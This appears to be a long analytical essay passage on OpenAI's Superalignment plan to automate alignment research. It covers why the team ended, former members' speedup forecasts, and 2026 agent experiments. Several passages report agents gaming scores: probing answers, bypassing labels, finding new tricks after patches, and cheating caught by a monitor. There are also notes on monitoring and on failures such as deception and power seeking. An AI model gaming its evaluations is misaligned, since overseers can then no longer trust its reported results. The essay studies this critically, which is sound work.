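The closure provides almost no evidence about whether an automated researcher could have made alignment research tens of times faster. Under the plan, people would do nearly all the work for the first three years, so nobody expected a large speedup by month ten. Because the team never got to try the method, critics who thought a 27-fold speedup was impossible can't cite the closure as evidence, and supporters can't blame it for the method's failure.

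The direct loss of human work was also small by the plan's arithmetic. At its 2023 pace, the team would have done less than one year's worth of research in ten months. If nobody had continued the work after May 2024 but the automated researcher had still arrived on time, a problem that would take people 30 years would have needed a speedup of 29 in the last year instead of 27.

The closure could do much more harm by delaying the automated researcher, because a six-month delay would raise the required speedup to 53. Others were building the underlying model, but the team was responsible for making it trustworthy enough to use, and that work is the most likely to be late if the people doing it leave.

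The ten months did test the assumption that OpenAI would keep giving the work compute and priority. This assumption is easy to overlook because it isn't a claim about AI, but all the calculations of how many virtual researchers the pledged compute could run depend on the company providing the chips.

Nobody has published how much of the promised compute the team received, so we can only illustrate the effect of a shortage. With a tenth of the compute, for example, the team could run a tenth as many copies of the automated researcher. The speedup would fall by less than that. Under S = L^λ, it would be 10^−λ times the speedup with full compute, or about a third if λ is 0.5.

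The next table starts from the earlier example of 200,000 copies for a team of 20, a labor multiplier of 10,000.

| λ | Speedup with all the compute | Speedup with a tenth of it | Share of the speed that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 631 | 126 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 8 | 50% |

At λ = 0.5, a tenth of the compute is still just enough for the 30-year problem, which needs a speedup of 27, but no longer enough for a 100-year problem, which needs 97. At λ = 0.7 it is enough for both, and at λ = 0.3 even the full amount is too little for either. A tenfold shortage therefore changes the outcome only when λ is near the middle of the range. Cutting the allocation to a hundredth would reduce the speedup at λ = 0.5 to 10, which is too little for the 30-year problem as well.

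The table leaves out experiments. Before the automated researcher exists, an alignment team uses nearly all its compute for experiments, so a shortage in the first years mainly slows experiments. One that would take a week on the team's full allocation takes ten weeks on a tenth of it. Researchers can run smaller experiments instead, but results can change with model size. In the weak-to-strong paper, the PGR for a given supervisor on chess puzzles fell as the student grew, which a team confined to small models might have missed.

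The trouble also came early, when the work needed far less compute than it would have needed in 2026. If the company was unwilling to supply the chips then, it would probably have been even less willing once they had become more valuable to it.

Leike may still have been right that a good plan would win more compute, because a company may reasonably refuse chips to a project with little to show and grant them to one that works. A working automated researcher would have been a much stronger argument than a paper about chess puzzles and language benchmarks. But according to Kahn's sources, the team's requests were turned down while it still had far less compute than OpenAI had publicly promised. It should not have had to argue again each quarter for compute within that promise.

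### Why the team ended

How much the closure tells us about similar plans depends on its cause, and people close to OpenAI have given several.

Much of the reporting points to the board crisis of November 2023. OpenAI's board fired Altman, the staff rebelled, and the company rehired him within days. Sutskever had voted for the firing and delivered the news to Altman. He later said he regretted his part in it. He left the board and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after this, and that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share.

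If this explanation is right, the closure resulted largely from one company's internal politics, and a similar plan elsewhere might do better. It would still need some protection, because a four-year project shouldn't lose its computing power when two executives fall out. A company could reduce that risk by setting a minimum amount of computing power for each quarter in advance and requiring the board to approve any cut.

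However, another of Kahn's sources said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the crisis worsened an existing problem, and the likelier cause is ordinary competition for chips. OpenAI had products to run and new models to train, and both brought in money or prestige sooner than alignment research could. Campbell's testimony about the growing focus on commercial products fits this explanation, although she was describing the company in general. This explanation is the more worrying one for anyone who wants to repeat the plan, because any company that sells AI is under the same pressure. A promise would help only if it were specific enough for outsiders to tell when the company had broken it.

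Loss of trust in the leadership could have ended the team even with enough compute. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, and Sutskever testified that he had distrusted Altman since well before the firing. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left in 2024, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. Some of this evidence comes from people in open conflict with Altman, and Sutskever's complaints were about much more than superalignment.

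If distrust was the main cause, more chips would not have kept the team together. OpenAI also could not have replaced the people who left with virtual researchers, because the plan relied on human experts to judge the results, and those experts have to believe that the company will listen if they find a problem.

OpenAI gave a more favorable account. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them apart. This could be an improvement, because alignment researchers who work next to the people training new models get earlier access to those models, and their methods are more likely to be used. If the work continued in this way, dissolving the Superalignment team reorganized the work without ending the plan.

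Holmes nevertheless thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The summer departures also weaken OpenAI's account, because a company can't spread people's expertise across its teams once they have left. We don't know why each of them left, but the group that produced the weak-to-strong paper was no longer intact.

The direction of the research also seems to have changed. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn read this as putting much more emphasis on testing the models then in development than on finding ways to make future, more powerful ones safe. Testing models before release makes sense, but the 2023 plan was meant to prepare for systems that did not exist yet. A team that works mainly on the next release is unlikely to have a method for superintelligence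 ready by a fixed date.

These explanations are compatible. Most plausibly, the vague pledge gave the team a weak claim on OpenAI's chips from the start, and the team then lost its best advocate in November 2023. OpenAI could still show that its account is correct by publishing how much compute it has given to superintelligence alignment since July 2023, across all its teams and separate from other safety work.

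## How former team members later described the speedup

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team before anyone could measure a speedup, but people who had worked on the plan kept making predictions about automated research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had done alignment research with Sutskever and the team for about a year, published detailed figures within weeks of the closure. OpenAI had fired him that April over an alleged leak, according to the Wikipedia article *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

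Aschenbrenner dedicated *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay on the future of AI, to Sutskever, and he thanked Sutskever, Leike and Burns for discussions that shaped his thinking. His agreement with them is therefore not independent support for the plan. He also wrote that he relied on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip, so we shouldn't read his numbers as OpenAI's internal estimates.

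### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

Aschenbrenner thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimated that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, day and night.

Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million researchers assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 1.7 a second. Estimates of what OpenAI's pledge could buy use rates from 10 to 350 tokens a second for each virtual worker. At 100 tokens a second, the same computing power would run 1.7 million researchers, and at 350 it would run about 480,000. Aschenbrenner said the exact number mattered little, as long as it was plausibly very large.

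Aschenbrenner also expected the copies to work much faster than people. A company could, for example, run only a million of them, but at 100 times human speed instead of about five times. They would still do the work of 100 million people, and the higher speed would suit research that has to happen in order. The automated researchers would then look for ways to make the models themselves faster, as people had already done. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came out a year after the original GPT-4 and ran about ten times as fast, with similar results on reasoning tests. He therefore expected 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed soon after automation began. Each would do a year's work in less than four days, and together they would do the work of ten billion people.

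Aschenbrenner expected all this labor to make research about ten times as fast, compressing a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. He described a tenfold gain from a million times the effort as conservative. Under the formula S = L^λ, it implies a λ of only 0.17. With that exponent, adding a million virtual workers to a team of 20 would make research six times as fast, far short of the 27 times that a 30-year problem requires. But λ mainly measures duplicated work, whereas Aschenbrenner thought the main limit was a shortage of chips for experiments, so alignment research that needs few experiments could speed up more.

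He gave several reasons why the limit would still allow a tenfold gain. Researchers can test many ideas at small scale, and the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that most projects could use three to ten times less compute by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments.

Aschenbrenner thought perhaps the most compelling objection came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to the most advanced models, presumably because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner answered that only a few thousand of them were comparable to researchers at AI companies, and that most had worked on other topics and didn't know the companies' unpublished methods. These differences make the academics a poor test of whether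 chips limit progress, but they don't show that chips were unimportant. He also mentioned rumors that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but wasn't making much faster progress.

### Applying his timetable to alignment

Aschenbrenner expected the tenfold pace to arrive in stages. AI would make AI research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026–27, at least 3 times as fast in 2027–28, and 10 or more times as fast in 2028–29. By the 2027–28 stage, AI would already be able to automate more than 90% of the work, which implies a speedup of at least 10 under the simple formula. Aschenbrenner's estimate for that stage is lower because it allows for the remaining human work and the difficulty of coordinating a huge automated organization.

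All of these figures are for AI progress in general, and he gave none for alignment research. Suppose, though, that a human team has done three years' worth of alignment research by mid-2026, and that the research then speeds up on the same timetable, going 2, 3 and 10 times as fast in successive years.

| Date | Years of work done at the 2023 pace |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 |
| Mid-2027 | 5 |
| Mid-2028 | 8 |
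| Mid-2029 | 18 |
| Mid-2030 | 28 |

A problem that would take people 10 years would be solved in the autumn of 2028, and a 30-year problem in the autumn of 2030. Both dates are after Leike's deadline. The second might also miss the more important deadline, the arrival of superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner expected by the end of the decade.

### The best chance and the most dangerous time

In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner wrote that people could not directly solve alignment for true superintelligence. They would have to align systems somewhat smarter than themselves, then use millions of copies of those systems to solve the rest of the problem. He thought using these copies well would be decisive.

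The same workforce would also be improving AI, and this frightened him. He thought a company might go from roughly human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones in less than a year. Human feedback would stop working just as mistakes became far more serious. The early systems would probably reason in written English, which people can read, but later ones might have entirely different designs and reason in a form nobody could follow.

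Aschenbrenner wanted people to have extremely high confidence in their alignment methods before each tenfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He estimated that algorithms were already improving about tenfold every two years. If a decade of such progress took one year, a tenfold gain would come about every ten weeks. Automated researchers could do a lot of work in that time, but people would have to read the results, argue about them, ask for more tests and decide whether to continue within the same period.

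Large training runs might make the steps in capability between models even bigger. Leike had found it somewhat reassuring that such runs take months. Aschenbrenner thought a company might therefore do only one or a few during the critical year, each combining several tenfold improvements. The bootstrapping plan works best when a model has to align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. A company could instead give up some of the gains to finish a run in days, which would allow smaller steps but leave less time between them.

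He wrote that companies should be willing to commit "a large fraction of their compute" to automated alignment research during this period if necessary, and elsewhere in the chapter he referred to a large majority. He gave no percentage, but either amount would be much more than OpenAI's fixed pledge would have provided by then.

A majority share would greatly increase alignment's gain in labor relative to capabilities research. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 AI workers, giving alignment 80% of them instead of 20% would raise that relative gain from 4.6 to 64. Part of the increase comes from giving capabilities research fewer workers, which would also delay superintelligence.

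Some of the compute would have to go to safeguards, and Aschenbrenner suggested that monitoring the AI workers might take as much compute as running them. That would halve the number of workers and, at λ = 0.5, cut the research speedup by about 30%.

Even so, he wasn't sure that automated alignment research could keep up. Alignment has fewer reliable measures of success than capabilities research, and an international race would create pressure to spend the chips on capabilities. He thought there was a "pretty reasonable shot" that existing approaches would mostly work for the first somewhat superhuman systems, but he was much more worried about what came next. His doubts predated the team's problems. In an earlier post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he wrote that he wasn't confident events would move slowly enough for people to use weaker AI systems to align stronger ones.

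### Leike at Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 and continued the same program. His team there studies how to align an automated alignment researcher, and its topics include scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization.

In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". He reported that people wrote most of the research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost all of it by the end of the year. Claude could also run standard procedures such as evaluations mostly by itself, and it did most of the reading of transcripts of what other models had said and done. It had passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team gives to job candidates.

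Leike did not say how much faster this made the research. The nearest thing to a figure is in a footnote about an informal poll from around November 2025, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

A manager who would rather have 75 people with the tools than 100 without them thinks the tools help each person get at least a third more done. A manager who would give up only 10% of the staff puts the gain at about 11%. The poll suggests that the tools were worth a labor multiplier of about 1.1 to 1.3. In the simple formula, that implies an automated share of only 10–25%, even though Claude was writing almost all of the code. Researchers still had to decide what the code should do and check that it worked as intended, and much of their job had never involved coding. The poll may understate the gain, because managers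 have other reasons not to give up staff.

### The time that research taste takes

Leike expected much larger gains once AI could do all the engineering. Humans would then contribute research taste, the judgment about which questions and results are worth pursuing. He wrote that these judgments took up a very small fraction of the time his colleagues spent on alignment research. He didn't say whether that meant 5%, which would limit the speedup to 20 times, or 1%, which would allow 100 times.

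He also suggested ways to manage with less taste. Models could try many ideas, including ones an experienced researcher would dismiss, and people could then filter the findings. The models could replicate the most interesting results many times. This replaces human judgment with compute, which may be expensive. If an experienced researcher chose a fruitful experiment one time in five and a model did so one time in 50, the model would need to run ten times as many experiments to get the same number of fruitful ones.

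A commenter on the essay doubted that taste can be separated from the rest of the work. A model that writes a large program makes dozens of small judgments about how to organize the code, which results to plot and which patterns to report. If the commenter is right, a team that automates the engineering also automates many judgments, without intending to and without checking them. Choosing the next project may well take a person only an hour, as Leike's remark implies, but finding the bad judgments in a month of automated work could take far longer.

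In April, after Anthropic had tested AI agents as alignment researchers, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research "requires research taste when evaluating". He said that his colleagues had therefore given the agents a problem in scalable oversight. If the agents made progress on it, automated researchers could move on to problems that people can supervise only weakly. His point about taste fits with his January remark only if people can judge results quickly or need to judge few of them. Judging a hundred times as many results in the same way would take much more of their time.

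The January essay reported little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, though Leike's team had focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. Leike thought automation could start in areas of alignment research that already had numerical measures of success. The PGR from the weak-to-strong experiments is one such measure.

### A smaller goal without a deadline

In 2023 the team aimed both to build the automated researcher and to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. In 2026 Leike wrote that his colleagues only had to build a model that was as good as they were at alignment research and that they trusted more than themselves to do it well, rather than align superintelligence directly. As in 2023, he argued that a system at their level could solve whatever they could.

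This argument is about ability and doesn't specify how long the work would take. A few copies working at human speed might need as many decades as the human team would. Leike acknowledged that time could be short, because automated research might also make AI capabilities improve much faster. However, he set no deadline for the work, so the essay doesn't imply any particular speedup.

He gave no probability of success either, though he had given Filan 85% on AXRP in 2023. He did say he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. His main evidence was that Anthropic's models had behaved much better in automated tests over six months of 2025, and that simple changes to their training had been enough to produce the improvement. He added that people could still read and understand what these models produced. Aligning models whose work people cannot understand remained an unsolved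 problem.

Leike expected to avoid that harder problem at first, because alignment researchers could follow the work of a human-level AI colleague. Aschenbrenner had doubted that there would be a human-level stage. He thought that by the time AI matched people at the hardest parts of research, it would be far better than them at coding and mathematics, and might submit a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented. People would then need scalable oversight to trust even the first automated researchers. This difference affects the schedule because people would have to develop that oversight at human pace, before the speedup began.

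### Sutskever and the search for another approach

Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion, though little else about it was public, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

In that interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that AI companies had become "locked into" one big idea, self-improving AI, because there were fewer ideas than companies. He wanted them to build an AI that reliably cares about sentient life instead. He did not connect this criticism to the Superalignment team, whose automated researcher was meant to make AI safer, not just more capable. Still, the team's plan also relied on each generation of AI to help produce the next. His alternative was a different goal for the system, not a faster way of doing research.

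Patel asked Sutskever whether an AI that learned as well as a person might become superhuman at machine learning research and keep improving itself. He also asked whether copies of the AI doing different jobs could pool what they learned. Sutskever replied that widespread use would probably bring rapid economic growth, but that it was hard to know how rapid. He did not estimate a speedup for research in general or for alignment research.

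Elsewhere in his answer, he described a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn any job. An automated researcher of this kind would need time to learn before it worked at full speed. In Leike's schedule, six months of learning would nearly double the speedup needed, just as a six-month delay would. The AI might learn much faster than that.

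Sutskever also thought that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He said nobody yet knew how to build the system that mattered, and that much depended on understanding why people generalize from experience so much better than AI does. He suggested that the difficulty of teaching an AI human values might be a case of the same problem. The 2023 plan included generalization, but as one of several topics for a human team to study before the automated researcher took over. If Sutskever is right that generalization is the main missing idea, running more copies of a model that lacks it may not help much.

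He had also come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because he thought even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will become until they see it. That view is hard to reconcile with a plan to do most of the research in one very fast year. His reported testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI* was about Altman's conduct and the company's leadership.

### From a multiplier to no figure

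After 2023, former team members gave no figure for how much they expected alignment research to speed up. Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure matches the lowest of Leike's three multiples, even though Aschenbrenner assumed far more workers than the millions Leike had mentioned. The two men were estimating different things, so the comparison doesn't show that expectations fell. Leike became more confident that the automated researcher was close but said less about how fast it would work.

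In these essays and interviews, none of the three blamed the idea of automating alignment research for the team's end. When Leike resigned, he complained about compute and priorities, and he went on to pursue the idea at another company. Aschenbrenner thought automation was probably the only way to align superintelligence, but complained that far too few people were working on the problem and that no AI company had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. Sutskever came closest to criticizing the idea when he expressed doubts about current methods, but he didn't say they explained what happened at OpenAI.

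| Speaker | Date | Speedup or workforce claimed | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Summer 2023 | 10, 100 or 1,000 times the research output; millions of virtual workers | AI does nearly all of the tasks, and people can tell which results are good |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 100 million human-equivalent researchers, later at 100 times human speed; AI algorithms improve 10 times as fast; no figure for alignment | The first somewhat superhuman systems are trustworthy, and companies give alignment a large fraction of compute if necessary |
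| Sutskever | November 2025 | No figure for research; rapid economic growth | Researchers come to understand reliable generalization |
| Leike | January 2026 | No multiplier; managers would give up 10–25% of headcount to keep AI tools | AI does all of the engineering, and people trust it more than themselves to do alignment research |
| Leike | April 2026 | No figure | Better scalable oversight, for problems that people can supervise only weakly |

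## Measured speedups against the plan's milestones

Leike wanted the automated researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026. That year Anthropic and OpenAI published results from AI agents, systems that work through a long task by themselves, for example by writing code, running it and reacting to what happens. The companies produced most of the figures themselves. The most detailed figures on alignment research come from two experiments at Anthropic.

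### Claude agents on the 2023 team's problem

The Superalignment team's best-known experiment trained strong models on a weaker model's labels. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that it had given the same problem to its model Claude.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel. The paper's five authors included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both former members of the Superalignment team. The agents proposed methods, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. Each time an agent submitted predictions, a server returned a score from 0 to 1 for performance gap recovered (PGR), the 2023 team's measure.

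The weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one about four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The 2023 team got its weakest results on a similar task.

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

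The agents' result was far better, but we can't calculate the research speedup from it. A speedup compares how long two teams need to reach the same result, and the humans never reached the agents' score of 0.97. The humans were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The two efforts took similar amounts of elapsed time, seven days for the humans and five for the agents.

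Wen and colleagues suggested that thousands of agents could "in principle" compress months of human research into hours. Doing three months of work, about 500 hours, in five hours would be a hundredfold speedup, the middle of Leike's three figures. However, training a model in this experiment took up to two hours, so an agent might have time for only two or three runs in a row. Thousands of agents could test thousands of ideas at once, but they would have little time to build on the results.

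The methods also didn't always work on other datasets or models. The researchers tested two of them on new mathematics and coding datasets, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both datasets, but the other failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there than on mathematics. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's knowledge, so a better attempt might succeed.

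The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels or the strong model's knowledge. Some found correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. The authors had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the authors patched the environment. People who use such agents therefore have to check the scoring as well as the results.

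### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

That August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a wider range of problems, covering ten alignment failures. Anthropic had already reported some success with *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

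| Failure | Behavior the agents had to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised to get past the model's training |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false when under pressure |
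| Hallucination | Making claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

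For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator scored the result.

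The score resembles the PGR. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. An agent therefore could not get a high score by doing well on some benchmarks and ignoring the others. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

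The agents improved the score on all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the trained models did better on almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%.

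Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and when scores are noisy, the highest is partly luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better than these 28. Chen and colleagues instead proposed that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

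The human researchers and the agents differed greatly in cost but not in working time. The researchers had 30 ideas for seven failures and spent up to about 34 hours on each failure. If the agents' 6.4 hours are elapsed time, five agents worked a combined 32 hours. At the study's hourly rates of $150 for a researcher and $4 for an agent, the human work cost up to $5,100 per failure and the agents' work about $130, not counting the chips for training. Cheap labor makes a large labor multiplier affordable, but the research speedup depends on how well the agents divide the work.

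In the ten-failure study, agents working on the same problem tended to choose the same approach: 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Such duplication would hold back a large team of copies. Agents in the weak-to-strong experiment also converged on a few ideas unless the researchers gave each one a different starting direction, which led to faster progress and a higher final score. But in Chen and colleagues' study, 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. Sharing results seems to help. When the researchers removed the agents' forum in a single test on sycophancy, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23% to 17%.

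Another experiment resembles a step in the bootstrapping plan, in which each model aligns a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early version to 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the ten failures, so a successor could pass it and still be unsafe in ways that nobody had tested for.

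Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and only one such attempt reached the top three for its problem. The low rate is reassuring, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers noted that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

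### AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had set itself a more general target. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that an AI system could do intern-level research by September 2026, and that a more advanced one would follow by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first target. It defined an "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

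This claim and the figures behind it are self-reported. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a day failing to fix a bug adds as much to the total as one that spends a day fixing it.

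Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown considerably. The company expected overall progress to increase by less than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

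Anthropic published its own index the same month, in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" is the second highest of six levels, which range from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At that level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share had been below 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026). In August, Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

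These figures are also self-reported. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had separate copies of Claude assign the levels. Claude may misjudge how much a person helped, especially when the records omit what people thought or discussed in person.

An outside estimate of the overall effect followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It used a combined score from many benchmarks to compare how fast Anthropic's model capabilities grew before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they grew 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

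The uncertainty is wider than that interval. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

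METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's earlier one. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic had reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's figure as at least 1.5 times and attributes part of the later increase to results from models that Anthropic had not yet released. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

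### The measurements on the plan's scale

None of these figures directly measures how much faster alignment research has become. To compare them with the plan, we have to assume that AI has sped up alignment research as much as it has sped up AI research in general.

| Measurement | Who reported it | Figure | Research speedup it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that Claude leads, August 2026 | Anthropic (self-reported) | 26% | 1.35 from that work alone |
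| Days of agent work per day of human work, August 2026 | OpenAI (self-reported) | 3.1 | 2 to 4, if an agent's hour is worth a person's |
| Growth in model capabilities since October 2025, relative to before | METR, using Anthropic's data | 1.9 | 1.9, or about 1.7 from AI |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with AI, autumn 2026 | Anthropic staff (self-reported to METR) | 12 | Unclear |

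The simple formula S = 1/(1 − f) gives a speedup of 1.35 for an automated share, f, of 26%. A speedup of 10, the lowest of Leike's three figures, requires automating 90% of the work. But someone still supervises the work that Claude leads, and if supervision takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, the speedup at 26% falls to 1.3. The index may also weight tasks differently from the formula, which counts hours of human time.

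AI also saves time on the tasks it doesn't lead. If it does 26% of the work without human time, halves the time people need for another 64%, and doesn't help with the last 10%, people spend 42% as long as before, and the speedup is 2.4. This may be why METR's estimate is higher than 1.35. But even if AI made all of the collaborative work instantaneous, the last 10% would limit the speedup to 10.

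Human review has already become a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, the relation behind the simple formula. People do even less of the company's safety monitoring. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further checks, and people read only about 50 of them. Those checks look for dangerous behavior, which usually takes less time than judging whether a piece of research is right.

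The staff's estimate of 12 times the productivity applies to users of Anthropic's most capable internal model and is about twice what staff reported with an earlier model a few months before. We should treat it with caution. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review of Anthropic's claims, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. People may also think of the tasks AI helped with most and forget the rest of the job.

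Even so, the estimate is relevant to the dispute between Anthropic and Redwood Research over how much more productive staff would need to be to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had thought it would take about ten times the gains it then observed, or roughly a 40-fold increase in productivity. METR found that progress was close to twice as fast when staff claimed a 12-fold increase, and if they exaggerated, the actual increase was even smaller. Factors other than AI account for some of the acceleration, but Redwood's view that Anthropic overestimated the required increase now looks more plausible.

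The same figures give a rough value for λ, the exponent in S = L^λ that measures how well extra labor turns into progress. If a labor multiplier of 12 produces a speedup of 1.7, λ is about 0.22. If the true multiplier is only 4, λ is 0.39. Leike's million virtual workers would increase labor 50,000-fold, which would make research 11 times as fast with the lower λ and 69 times as fast with the higher one. A 30-year problem needs a speedup of 27, which lies between the two. This is a very long extrapolation, and both values of λ are probably too low, because the staff's answers describe the latest tools while METR's figure is an average over a year in which the tools were mostly worse.

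The speedups so far are much smaller than the plan's last year would require. If alignment research had gone at 1.9 times its 2023 pace from October 2025, the team would have done about 3.7 years' worth of work by mid-2026 instead of three. A 30-year problem would then require a 26-fold speedup in the final year instead of a 27-fold one. If the pace stayed at 1.9 times until the deadline, the team would have done less than six of the 30 years' worth of work.

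### Questions without a score

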